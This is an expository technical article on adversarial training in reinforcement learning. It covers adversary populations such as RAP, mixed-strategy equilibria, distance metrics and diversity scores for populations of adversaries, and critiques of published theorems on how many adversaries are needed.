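# Diversity among adversaries in adversarial training for reinforcement learning

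## Training an agent against several adversaries

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents train in a simulator and do badly when conditions differ from it, such as when a limb is heavier, the floor is slippery or a sensor is noisy. One remedy is adversarial training, in which a second learner, the adversary, disturbs the agent during training and earns reward when the agent does badly. This exposes the agent to hard conditions before deployment. Some methods train the agent against a population of adversaries so that each can find different weaknesses. This works only if the adversaries differ, but in many of these methods the only sources of difference are random starting points and sampling noise. It is an open question whether these make the adversaries different enough, and whether the differences are what make the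 agent robust.

### The max-min objective

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. A policy maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with weights θ. One run through the task is an episode or rollout, and its return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

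An adversary brings a second set of parameters, φ. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, write R(θ, φ) for the expected return of agent θ under disturbance by adversary φ. The aim of training is then

max over θ of min over φ of R(θ, φ).

The goal is to find the agent with the highest expected return against whichever adversary lowers its return the most. With an exact solution, no adversary in the permitted set could push the agent's expected return below this worst-case value. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on which adversaries are in the set. If the set includes physically impossible conditions, the agent gives up performance in real conditions to do better in impossible ones, a problem that Dong and colleagues illustrate with a helicopter controller.

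In practice, training methods improve the two players by gradient steps rather than solving the inner minimum exactly, because R is a complicated function of φ with many local minima. The adversary's reward at each step is −r, the negative of the agent's, which makes the game zero-sum. Training one agent against one adversary remains common, and *UACER* (2025) does so with rewards r and −r. It uses the word "diversity" for the several networks that estimate the return, not for adversaries.

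### What an adversary can control

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) let the adversary apply forces to a robot's body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The adversary pushed on the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a walker, and the torso and both feet of a two-legged "half-cheetah". The researchers chose these points in advance, based on what they knew about each robot's weaknesses.

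Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, considered two ways for an adversary to disturb the agent's own actions. In the replacement model, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α, which resembles a sudden shove. In the blending model, the robot always carries out the mixture (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's action and b the adversary's. This is closer to a steady force, or to a robot that weighs more than its designers thought.

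Other adversaries alter only what the agent perceives, such as a sensor reading. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation affects an episode only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas disturbing the dynamics changes the next state and everything after it. An adversary may also set physical parameters of the environment, such as friction or mass.

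The same formula covers an adversary that acts at every step and one that picks the friction of the floor before the episode begins, because φ only has to determine how the agent's surroundings behave. For an adversarial policy, φ is the weights of a network, while for an adversarial environment it is a short list of numbers that stays fixed during the episode. Schott and colleagues make the equivalence explicit by describing the adversary as a change to the agent's transition function or observation function, and the agent as part of the dynamics of the adversary's environment.

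Pinto and colleagues argued that training against forces should prepare a robot for unfamiliar friction, since high friction can be modeled as extra forces at the points of contact. But Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that an adversary that adds to the agent's actions can imitate only some changes in the dynamics, and probably not large changes in the mass or friction of single joints.

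### Pure and mixed strategies

A player with a pure strategy uses the same policy in every episode. A player with a mixed strategy holds a probability distribution over policies and draws one for each episode. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, write the mixed version of the game as

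max over p of min over q of E[R(θ, φ)], with θ drawn from p and φ drawn from q,

where p is a distribution over agents and q a distribution over adversaries. They stress that a pure equilibrium may not exist, in which case a method that trains one agent against one adversary is searching for something that is not there.

Vinitsky and colleagues give an example of how training against a single adversary can go wrong. A robot learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the adversary is one deterministic policy, the wind in a given state always comes from the same side, and the robot can learn to push back with exactly the right force. When the wind stops, the robot still pushes and may fall over.

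Some invented returns make the structure of the example easier to see. Say the robot can lean north, lean south or walk carefully.

| Gait | Wind from the north | Wind from the south | Each wind in half the episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Walk carefully | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Leaning north is best against a wind that always blows from the north. The adversary's best reply is a south wind, the agent's best reply to that is to lean south, and the cycle repeats. No pairing of one gait with one wind is an equilibrium. If the adversary instead draws the direction at random at the start of each episode, the careful gait is best as long as the probability of a north wind is between 0.3 and 0.7. The careful gait is also the max-min choice, because its worst case is 7 and the others' is 0. But finding the max-min choice requires knowing the true worst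 case for each gait, and an agent in training meets only the wind that its current adversary produces.

The example assumes that the agent cannot work out the direction early in the episode and adjust. This was true in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, where the agents had no memory they could use to identify the adversary they faced.

Randomness within a single policy does not solve the problem. Policies for continuous control usually output the mean and spread of a Gaussian and sample a new action from it at every step. If the spread is small, the wind is nearly predictable and the agent can cancel it, and if the spread is large, the gusts from north and south average out over the episode. Neither setting produces a strong wind that persists from one side in some episodes and from the other side in the rest. Producing such a wind requires drawing a whole policy at the start of each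 episode and keeping it until the episode ends.

How much mixing matters depends on what the adversary controls, and sometimes the agent itself has to randomize. Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic agent can always be optimal in their replacement model, but not always in their blending model. Their counterexample has a single state, and the reward is x² for an executed action x between −1 and 1. Suppose the adversary's weight α is 0.1. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, so the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't tell which direction would reduce the reward, and the agent gets at least 0.81 on average.

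### The RAP algorithm

In Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), Vinitsky and colleagues gave the adversary's side a simple mixed strategy that picks uniformly at random among several networks. The chosen network adds its action to the agent's.

1. Initialise the agent θ and n adversaries φ₁, …, φₙ with random weights.
2. At the start of each rollout, draw an index i uniformly from 1 to n, and run the agent with adversary i until the episode ends.
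3. Store the trajectory twice, with reward r at each step for the agent and −r for adversary i.
4. After a batch of rollouts, update every network with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that limits how far a policy moves in one update. The agent learns from all the rollouts, and each adversary only from those in which it took part.
5. Repeat from the second step until training converges.

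Every adversary sees the same state as the agent. The agent's actions lie between −1 and 1 and the adversary's between −0.25 and 0.25. The researchers clip the two separately, because clipping their sum would let the agent cancel the disturbance by staying at the edge of its range. A larger population can cover more kinds of disturbance, but each member gets less training because the researchers hold the total number of simulated steps constant. An adversary in a population of five receives about a fifth of the data that a lone adversary would.

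The objective is now

max over θ of min over φ₁, …, φₙ of the average of R(θ, φ₁), …, R(θ, φₙ).

Each adversary appears in a term of its own, so the inner minimum splits into n separate problems, all of them the same problem. If one adversary is the worst possible for the agent, n copies of it solve the inner problem perfectly, and the value equals that of training against a single adversary. Nothing in the formula rewards difference. Dong and colleagues prove a matching result for an agent that faces the worst of m learned adversaries, and they conclude that the benefit of a population lies in the process of optimisation, since the solutions are the same. (Their own method averages over the k adversaries that currently hurt the agent most. RAP is the special case in which k is the whole population.)

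Any diversity among the adversaries must therefore come from the training process. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on random initialisation of the networks and noise in the gradient estimates, with nothing in the objective or update rule that explicitly pushes adversaries apart. They expect all the adversaries to become the same if the task has only one failure mode, meaning one distinct way of making the agent perform badly. With more failure modes, they expect the adversaries to diversify, because an agent that overfits to one adversary becomes vulnerable to another. They judge these sources of diversity to be "sufficient for our purposes". In the experiments behind that judgement, the agent earned more reward than with a single adversary, but this does not show how much the adversaries differed.

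### Populations as particles

Some authors call the members of a population particles, meaning that together they represent a distribution, here the adversary's mixed strategy q. *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi et al., 2020) represents a mixed strategy as a set of particles, each with a position and a weight. The position is a pure strategy, such as the parameters φᵢ of one adversary, and the weight is the probability of drawing it. Gradient steps change both. *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium of Continuous Games* (Wang and Chizat, 2022) also updates the weights and positions of a finite set of points.

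On this reading, RAP is a particle method with every weight fixed at 1/n, although Vinitsky and colleagues suggest only that RAP may approximate a mixed equilibrium. The particle view clarifies collapse, in which several adversaries converge to the same behaviour. Five particles at one position represent the same distribution as a single particle there, so a collapsed population is equivalent to a pure strategy, however many networks it contains.

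Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove a law of large numbers, under which the movement of the particles approaches that of an idealised continuous distribution as their number grows. RAP's main experiments use three or five adversaries, and the result guarantees little at that size. Researchers who do treat adversaries as particles often add noise or repulsion to the updates, but RAP does not.

### Where a mixture gets its diversity

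There are other ways to obtain a mixture of adversaries besides training a population side by side. Schott and colleagues classify the methods by the source of the adversaries' diversity and by how the adversary acts during a rollout.

In self-mixture, all the variety comes from the history of a single adversary. An example is neural fictitious self-play, which trains two networks. One learns the best response to the current agent, and the other learns to imitate the average of the best responses so far. Rollouts use the first network with probability η and the second with probability 1 − η.

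Mixtures over a population keep a pool of separate adversaries and draw from it. The draw can be uniform, as in RAP, or favour some members. Policy-space response oracles repeatedly add a new best response to the pool and recalculate the draw probabilities by solving the game between the policies collected so far. In the survey, a population may include old snapshots of an adversary as well as adversaries that are still learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes population-based methods only in terms of snapshots. Each player trains against earlier versions of its opponent, and drawing uniformly from those versions gives fictitious self-play.

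Schott and colleagues treat EPOpt separately, since it does no mixing during the rollout. It runs a batch of episodes across a fixed collection of environments and updates the agent only on the fraction with the lowest returns. The diversity depends on which environments the designer included.

Past snapshots of an adversary differ because each learned to beat the agent as it was at the time. In the wind example, the adversary learns to blow from the north while the robot leans south, and from the south after the robot switches sides, so a pool that keeps both snapshots contains both winds. The adversaries in RAP all train against the same agent at the same time, so only their starting weights and the noise in their data make them differ.

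## Distances between adversaries and scores for a whole population

Five adversary networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly end training with different weights, even if all five push the robot in the same way. An adversary's weights determine its actions, its actions change the episode, and the episode produces a return. Two adversaries can match at one of these stages and differ at another, so whether a population counts as diverse depends on which stage one compares. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that research on reinforcement learning has no consistent definition of diversity.

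### Network weights

The simplest distance is the Euclidean one between the two lists of weights:

d(φ, φ′) = √(Σⱼ (φⱼ − φ′ⱼ)²).

The distance between two adversaries' weights takes almost no compute to calculate, since it needs no simulation. But many different lists of weights produce the same policy. Take an adversary with one input s and two hidden units, whose output is 2·tanh(s) − tanh(3s). Listing each hidden unit's input weight and then its output weight gives (1, 2, 3, −1). If the two units swap places, the list becomes (3, −1, 1, 2). The distance between the lists is √26, or about 5.1, yet both networks give the same output for every s because they add the same two terms. A layer of n hidden units has n! such orderings, and the networks that Dong and colleagues trained had three layers of 256 units. Two networks with separate random starts are unlikely to arrive at the same ordering,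 so their weights will usually be far apart even if they behave identically.

Adversaries can also behave very differently when the distance between their weights is small. Suppose the wind's force is tanh(1000b), where b is an adversary's single weight and a positive force means wind from the north. With b = 0.01 the wind blows from the north at almost full strength, and with b = −0.01 it blows equally hard from the south, although the two weights are only 0.02 apart.

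### Actions in the same states

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare policies by their actions. They pick a set of states, feed each state to every policy, and join the resulting actions into one long vector per policy, which they call a behavioral embedding. If b(φ) is the vector for adversary φ, the distance is

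d(φ, φ′) = ‖b(φ) − b(φ′)‖.

Parker-Holder and colleagues measured the distance between two policies by comparing their actions in the same set of states. In one set of experiments they used only 20 randomly chosen states. Swapping hidden units in a network, along with their weights, doesn't change its actions, so the distance between the original network and the rearranged one is zero. Their populations were made up of agents exploring a task, with no adversaries, but the same distance can be used for adversaries because an adversarial policy also maps states to actions.

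When policies output probabilities, one can average the total variation distance over the sampled states. For discrete actions, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If two wind adversaries blow from the same side in nine of ten states and from opposite sides in the tenth, the average is 0.1. Total variation is a poor choice for deterministic adversaries with continuous actions, because in each state it is either 0 or 1, so forces of 0.20 and 0.21 are as far apart as 0.20 and −0.20.

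Every distance of this kind depends on the states used to compute it. If two adversaries differ only in states that the agent never enters, the distance between them is positive, but the agent's training is the same with either one. Sampling states from the agent's episodes avoids this, but then the distance changes whenever the agent does. Parker-Holder and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the states and reported that their method was not very sensitive to the choice.

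Weighting all states equally can also hide important differences between adversaries. A shove may do nothing while a hopper is stable but knock it over as it lands, so two adversaries that agree in 19 of 20 states can have very different effects if the twentieth is the landing. Distances between state-action visitation distributions partly address this because they depend on what happens during the episodes.

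### Environment parameters

When φ lists physical parameters such as friction and mass, each entry has a fixed meaning, so nothing like the swapping of hidden units can occur. The entries do have different units, and a difference of 1 in friction is enormous while a difference of 1 gram in mass is negligible. A common remedy is to divide each difference by the range sⱼ that the designer allows for that parameter:

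d(φ, φ′) = √(Σⱼ ((φⱼ − φ′ⱼ)/sⱼ)²).

Equal changes in a parameter may not have equal effects. Floors with friction 0.1 and 0.3 are as far apart as floors with friction 1.5 and 1.7, but a robot may slip on the floor with friction 0.1 and grip the other three. Parameters can also cancel out. Doubling both the mass of a cart and the force of its motor leaves its acceleration unchanged, so two settings that are far apart can be the same environment for the agent.

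### Returns

Dong and colleagues skip behavior altogether and compare adversaries by what they cost the agents. Each adversary φ assigns a return R(θ, φ) to every possible agent θ. The distance between two adversaries is the largest gap between the returns they assign to the same agent:

d(φ, φ′) = sup over θ of |R(θ, φ) − R(θ, φ′)|.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no gap exceeds. In the wind example, the gap between the two winds is 10 for either of the leaning robots and 0 for the careful one. The distance is therefore 10, but a researcher who tested only the careful robot would conclude that the two winds were the same.

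The metric is difficult to apply in practice because its supremum ranges over all agents, and a training run normally produces only one. Testing a handful of agents gives a lower bound on the distance, so one large gap proves that two adversaries differ, but if every gap is small, an untested agent might still separate them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that checking even one pair of adversaries is hard.

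The metric also doesn't measure how an agent fails. One adversary might trip the robot forwards and another backwards, with each agent in a test getting the same return against both. If the test included an agent that leans forwards, its returns against the two adversaries would probably differ.

### Packings and Theorem 1

An ε-packing is a finite set of adversaries in which any two are more than ε apart. The packing is maximal if no other adversary can be added, which means that every adversary outside it lies within ε of one inside it.

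Dong and colleagues' Theorem 1 uses this to replace an infinite set of adversaries with a finite one. For any agent, let φ* be the adversary that lowers its return the most. Some member of the maximal packing is within ε of φ*, so the agent's return against that member is at most ε above its true worst case. Its return against the most harmful member of the packing is no higher. Testing an agent against only the packing therefore gives its worst-case return to within ε, and the same packing works for every agent.

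The guarantee requires the packing to be maximal, because adversaries can be far apart and still all be mild. If the worst adversary leaves an agent with a reward of 0, and the packing consists of two others that leave it with 7 and 9, the estimate of the worst case is 7 too high.

In Theorem 1, Dong and colleagues also state that if no two adversaries are more than r_max apart, a maximal ε-packing has at least r_max/ε members, rounded up. In the surrounding text, they treat this as the number of adversaries that suffices and conclude that roughly 1/ε are needed. A lower bound can't support that conclusion, because the packing could be far larger than the bound.

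The lower bound is also wrong as stated. Suppose a set contains only two adversaries, at distance 10 from each other, and ε is 1. The two form a maximal packing because there are no others to add, but the theorem requires at least ten members. The proof relies on the fact that balls of radius ε/2 around the members do not overlap. This limits how many members can fit, but the assumptions don't guarantee that any adversaries lie between two distant ones. If one can move between any two adversaries in the set without a jump, a weaker bound of r_max/(2ε) holds.

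Covering every possible adversary can take far more than r_max/ε members. Suppose there are three agents and the adversaries can produce any combination of returns between 0 and 10 for them. Each adversary is then a point in a cube with sides of length 10. If ε = 1, the adversaries within reach of a given member fill a cube with sides of at most 2, so covering the whole cube takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 members, while r_max/ε is 10. With ten agents, it takes 5¹⁰ members, or almost ten million.

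Yet in this example a single adversary, the one that leaves every agent with 0, solves the inner minimisation. Almost all of the 125 members represent adversaries that are not the worst for any agent, so the size of a packing is a poor guide to how many adversaries an agent needs to train against.

### Random draws and Theorem 2

Theorem 2 concerns one fixed agent and m adversaries drawn independently from some distribution σ. It does not require the adversaries to be far apart.

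1. Assume that moving a distance c in the space of adversaries changes the agent's return by at most L_φ·c. Any adversary within ε/L_φ of the worst one, φ*, then leaves a return within ε of the worst case.
2. Assume that σ puts a probability of at least L_σ·c on the adversaries within distance c of φ*. Each draw is then close enough with probability at least p = (L_σ/L_φ)ε.
3. The probability that all m draws miss is at most (1 − p)ᵐ.
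4. This is no more than δ if m ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

(The last lines of the printed proof have ≤ in place of ≥. Dividing by the logarithm, which is negative, reverses the inequality, and the theorem itself has it the right way round.)

For p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so 59 adversaries are enough for a 95% chance of success. Dong and colleagues used ten adversaries in their experiments. With p = 0.05, ten random draws would succeed about 40% of the time, and five about 23%. If p is 0.005, the required number rises to 598.

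The result therefore depends on p, which can be tiny. Suppose there are ten parameters, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a draw is close enough if every parameter is within 0.1 of its worst value. The probability is 0.2 for one parameter and 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, for all ten. The formula then gives about 29 million adversaries. A neural network has many thousands of weights, so random networks are very unlikely to be near the worst one unless a large share of all networks is about equally harmful. Step 2 avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the probability shrinks no faster than in proportion to the distance. Dong and colleagues say they chose this assumption to keep the presentation simple and that other density conditions would give similar results.

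Both theorems concern fixed adversaries. Dong and colleagues let theirs learn because they had no practical way to construct a packing or to find a distribution concentrated near φ*. A population that trains alongside an agent is neither a maximal packing nor a set of independent draws, so neither theorem's count applies to it. The theorems also give no reason to expect separately initialised adversaries to differ, because Theorem 1 assumes the separation and Theorem 2 doesn't need it.

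### The cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix is the practical counterpart of the return metric. The researcher freezes all the policies, pairs every agent with every adversary, including those from other training runs, and plays the same number of episodes with each pair. Each row is an agent, each column is an adversary, and each cell holds the pair's average return. If four agents each trained against their own five adversaries, the table has 4 × 20 = 80 cells, and 50 episodes per cell makes 4,000 episodes. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang et al., 2021) describes the same kind of table for two-player games, where a new policy adds a row or column and new simulations fill in the missing cells.

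*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) gives an example from cooperative games, in which a team of agents has to win a StarCraft II battle while an adversary controls one of its members. Kazari and Dán trained teams by three existing methods, one of them a version of RAP adapted to teams, and tested each team against the adversaries from all three. The cells of the table are win rates in a five-unit scenario.

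| Team trained with | Adversary from EIR-MAPPO | Adversary from Gen-Maxmin | Adversary from RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| RAP | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Comparing two columns shows how much those adversaries differ. The largest gap between the Gen-Maxmin and RAP columns is 0.63, in the row of the Gen-Maxmin team, so these two adversaries are at least 0.63 apart in Dong and colleagues' metric, with win rate in place of return. But the EIR-MAPPO team wins between 15% and 20% of its battles against each of the three adversaries. A win rate of 0.2 from 50 episodes has a standard error of about 0.06, so that row alone can't distinguish the three.

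Each row shows how far a team's robustness extends beyond the adversary it trained with. The Gen-Maxmin team wins 64% of the time against its own adversary but 1% against the one from RAP. The diagonal alone, where each team meets its own adversary, would not show this drop.

Each cell also holds only an average, which hides how much the returns vary between episodes. If an agent gets 5 in every episode against one adversary and alternates between 0 and 10 against another, both cells will hold a 5. Keeping the return of each episode distinguishes the two cases and requires no extra episodes.

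### Sorting adversaries by severity

Kazari and Dán also use returns to decide which adversaries to train in the first place. They begin with a reference team that trained without any adversary. Let V_max be its return when nobody interferes, V_min its return under the worst possible attack, and V its return under the attack in question. The severity of the attack is

η = (V_max − V)/(V_max − V_min),

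which is 0 for a harmless adversary and 1 for the worst. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bands and train one adversary in each. In the StarCraft scenario above, V_max is 15.3 and V_min is 4, so an attack that leaves the reference team with 8 has a severity of 7.3/11.3, or 0.65. With K = 4, it belongs to the third band.

Each adversary plays some episodes with the reference team, to check that the team's return is still inside the adversary's band, and others with the team in training, to measure how much harm the adversary does to it. The update pushes down the return of the team in training and adds a penalty that grows as the reference team's return approaches the edge of the band. The adversaries cannot all become the worst attack, because only one band includes that attack.

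This guarantees a spread in severity but not different failure modes. To prove that no band is empty, Kazari and Dán mix the worst attack with cooperative play, choosing the attack's action with probability α. As α goes from 0 to 1, the return falls continuously from V_max to V_min and passes through every band. Four adversaries in four bands could therefore be one attack at four strengths. Conversely, two attacks with nothing in common fall into the same band if they lower the reference team's return by the same amount.

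Kazari and Dán do prove that adversaries of different severity must act differently to some extent. They measure the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. The average over all pairs of bands is at least

(1 − γ)²(V_max − V_min)²(K − 2)/(12K),

provided that rewards lie between −1 and 1. For K = 2 the bound is zero, since both adversaries may sit at the border between the two bands. For K = 4, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 11.3 between V_max and V_min, it is about 0.0005. That is compatible with almost identical behavior.

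An adversary's severity against the reference team also poorly predicts its severity against other teams. Kazari and Dán's finished team won 66%, 55%, 60% and 70% of its battles against the adversaries from bands one to four, so it did best against the nominally most severe band. The RAP team won 79%, 39%, 9% and 8%, so the last two bands were almost equally severe for it.

Adding bands helped in some scenarios. Against an attack that the team had not met in training, its win rate in the same scenario was 16% with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. In a scenario with ten units, the win rate stayed between 87% and 89%. Each extra band brings another adversary network and more training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a wider spread of severities from that of more adversaries.

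### Scores for a whole population

Scoring a whole population requires combining these pairwise distances into a single number. The obvious choice is the mean over all pairs, but large distances in one part of the population can then make up for duplicates in another. Parker-Holder and colleagues illustrate this with a small task that has five optimal policies. Each policy's actions in two states place it on a plane, with four policies at the corners (±1, ±1) of a square and the fifth at its centre. The mean distance between the five is 1.93. Replacing the central policy with a second copy of the one at (1, 1) raises the mean to 2.05, although the population now has one behavior fewer.

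Taking the minimum over all pairs avoids this, because a single pair of duplicates brings the score to zero, but the score then stays at zero however varied the other members are. *DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which studies agents that learn several strategies for one task, uses a compromise. It averages each strategy's distance to its nearest neighbor. This is a stricter requirement than an average over the whole set, as the paper says, but a set with duplicates can still score above zero. If two strategies coincide and a third is at distance 9 from both, the score is (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3.

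Parker-Holder and colleagues use a determinant. They first convert each distance into a similarity,

k(φ, φ′) = exp(−d(φ, φ′)²/(2ℓ²)),

which is 1 for identical behavior and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls. The similarities form a matrix K with ones on its diagonal, and the score is det K. One can picture each member as an arrow of length 1, with similar members pointing in similar directions. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. For two members it is 1 − k², which is 1 if they are unrelated, 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0 if they are identical. Two identical arrows in a larger population flatten the box, so the determinant is 0 whenever the population contains a duplicate.

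The effective number of members is a score that comes from ecology, where it describes how many species a habitat has after allowing for rare ones. *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts it to any collection of items with a similarity matrix. One divides K by the number of members n and finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

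effective number = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

For a population of n members, the Vendi Score is 1 if all members are identical and n if they are all unrelated. *VendiRL* (2025) applies it to the skills that a reinforcement-learning agent acquires. The computation needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of n, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), but this is not a concern for a population of five.

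If two adversaries are identical and a third is unrelated to both, the similarity matrix has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0, and its determinant, which is their product, is 0. Dividing the eigenvalues by 3 gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which have an entropy of 0.637, and the exponential of that is 1.89. The result is slightly below 2 because one of the two behaviors is twice as common as the other, so an agent that draws its adversary at random will meet it twice as often.

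The next table gives all four scores for several populations. A, B and C stand for unrelated behaviors with similarity 0 and distance 1.

| Population | Mean distance | Minimum distance | Determinant | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, A, B | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.89 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A, A, B, C | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

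The effective number is the most useful of the four for judging collapse, because it distinguishes a population that has merged completely from one with a single redundant member. The determinant and the minimum distance are better for detecting whether any duplicate exists. The determinant is also hard to compare between populations of different sizes. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is 0.5 for three members and 0.19 for five, while the effective number rises from 2.38 to 3.41.

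*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of effective numbers, some of which give less weight to rare behaviors. The variant of order 2 is 1/Σᵢ λᵢ², which equals 1.8 for the population A, A, B.

Both matrix scores depend heavily on ℓ. Three adversaries at distance 1 from one another have an effective number of 3.00 if ℓ is 0.1, 2.13 if ℓ is 1, and 1.02 if ℓ is 10. A researcher could report almost any degree of diversity for them by choosing ℓ after measuring the distances. Parker-Holder and colleagues tried six similarity functions and their trained agents earned similar rewards with most of them, but this doesn't settle how to interpret the score itself. One safeguard is to fix ℓ in advance, for instance by basing it on the distance between two adversaries that a person would clearly call different.

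### Scores on payoff matrices

None of the four scores depends on whether the adversaries do any harm, unless the underlying distance does. Three adversaries that wave the robot's arms about in three harmless ways can have an effective number of 3. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) raises this objection to diversity measures in general and proposes one that counts only strong players. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, every member of a population can play every other. Let A be the table of payoffs and p the mixed strategy at the Nash equilibrium. The effective diversity is

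Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, 0).

Only members with nonzero probability in the equilibrium contribute to the score, and only through the opponents they beat. For rock, paper and scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each pᵢ is 1/3 and there are three winning pairs, so the score is 3/9, or about 0.33. If one member beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that member alone and the score is 0.

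Perez Nieves and colleagues object that weak players may be good at niche tasks or serve as stepping stones to stronger ones. Their alternative treats each policy's row in the payoff table M as a description of it, uses the products of the rows, MMᵀ, as similarities, and defines the diversity as

Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹).

Here I is the identity matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is the expected size of a random subset of the population, chosen by a rule that rarely picks similar policies together. Each eigenvalue μ of MMᵀ adds μ/(1 + μ) to the score. Unlike the determinant, the score does not drop to zero when the population contains a duplicate.

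In one of their examples, rock-paper-scissors gains a fourth strategy that wins 0.4 against each of the other three. The effective diversity falls from 0.33 to 0 because the new strategy dominates, but the expected size rises from 1.5 to 2.15.

Effective diversity does not apply directly to adversarial training, because adversaries play against agents and never against one another. *Pick Your Battles* (2021) extends it to games that are not zero-sum, which is a different problem. Perez Nieves and colleagues' score needs only the rows of a table, so one can apply it to a transposed cross-play matrix, with a row for each adversary and a column for each agent.

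The score then depends on the scale of the returns. Suppose two agents both get returns of 3,000 against one adversary, and get 3,000 and 3,010 against another. The score is 1.96 out of a possible 2, although the adversaries are nearly indistinguishable and the gap of 10 could easily be noise. Dividing all the returns by 3,000 first lowers the score to 0.80, the same as for two identical adversaries.

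## State-action visitation distributions as evidence

The state-action visitation distribution gives the share of time an agent spends in each state-action pair when it faces a particular adversary. It keeps much more information about an episode than the return, which is a single number. If two adversaries lead the agent to different state-action pairs, that is some evidence that they behave differently. The strength of the evidence depends on how the researcher collects the data, and a careless estimate can show large differences between identical adversaries.

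### Definition

Take an agent with fixed weights and pair it with adversary i. The distribution is

dᵢ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where P is the probability that state s and action a occur together at step t. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes the whole distribution add up to 1. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, use the same definition for an agent inside a learned model of its environment. The model is the adversary in their method. Its updates lower the agent's return while keeping its predictions close to a fixed log of real data.

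With γ = 0.99, step 100 has 37% of the weight of the first step, and step 500 has less than 1%. A shove that knocks the robot over at step 500 therefore hardly changes the distribution. Counting every step equally avoids this problem but weakens the connection to the discounted return.

Episodes that end in a fall also need an extra state that means "episode over". If an adversary trips the robot after 20 steps and the episode ends there, those steps carry 18% of the total weight, and the extra state should get the remaining 82%. If the researcher leaves this state out and rescales the 20 steps to carry all the weight, the data consist mostly of ordinary walking, and the adversary that trips the robot fastest seems the most harmless.

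If the reward depends only on the state and the recorded action, the visitation distribution determines the agent's expected return, Σ dᵢ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), so two adversaries with the same distribution leave the agent with the same expected return. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap in returns is at most the total variation distance between the distributions, divided by 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 1, where the highest possible return is 100. But adversaries with very different distributions can also produce equal returns.

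### Whose action, and which agent

A single step can involve three actions: the agent's action a, the adversary's action b, and the action the robot carries out, which is a + b in RAP.

Recording the agent's action along with the state often adds no information to the exact distribution. If the agent has no memory and observes the true state, then dᵢ(s, a) = dᵢ(s)·π(a|s), where π is the agent's policy. This policy is the same for every adversary, so all differences between adversaries come from the state distribution dᵢ(s). The action adds information if the agent has a memory or if the adversary falsifies the agent's observations.

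Recording the adversary's actions shows what it does, even when its force has no effect on the robot. Comparing adversaries this way is close to using the action distance of Parker-Holder and colleagues, with each state weighted by how often it occurs. An adversary that only sets the friction before the episode has no action to record.

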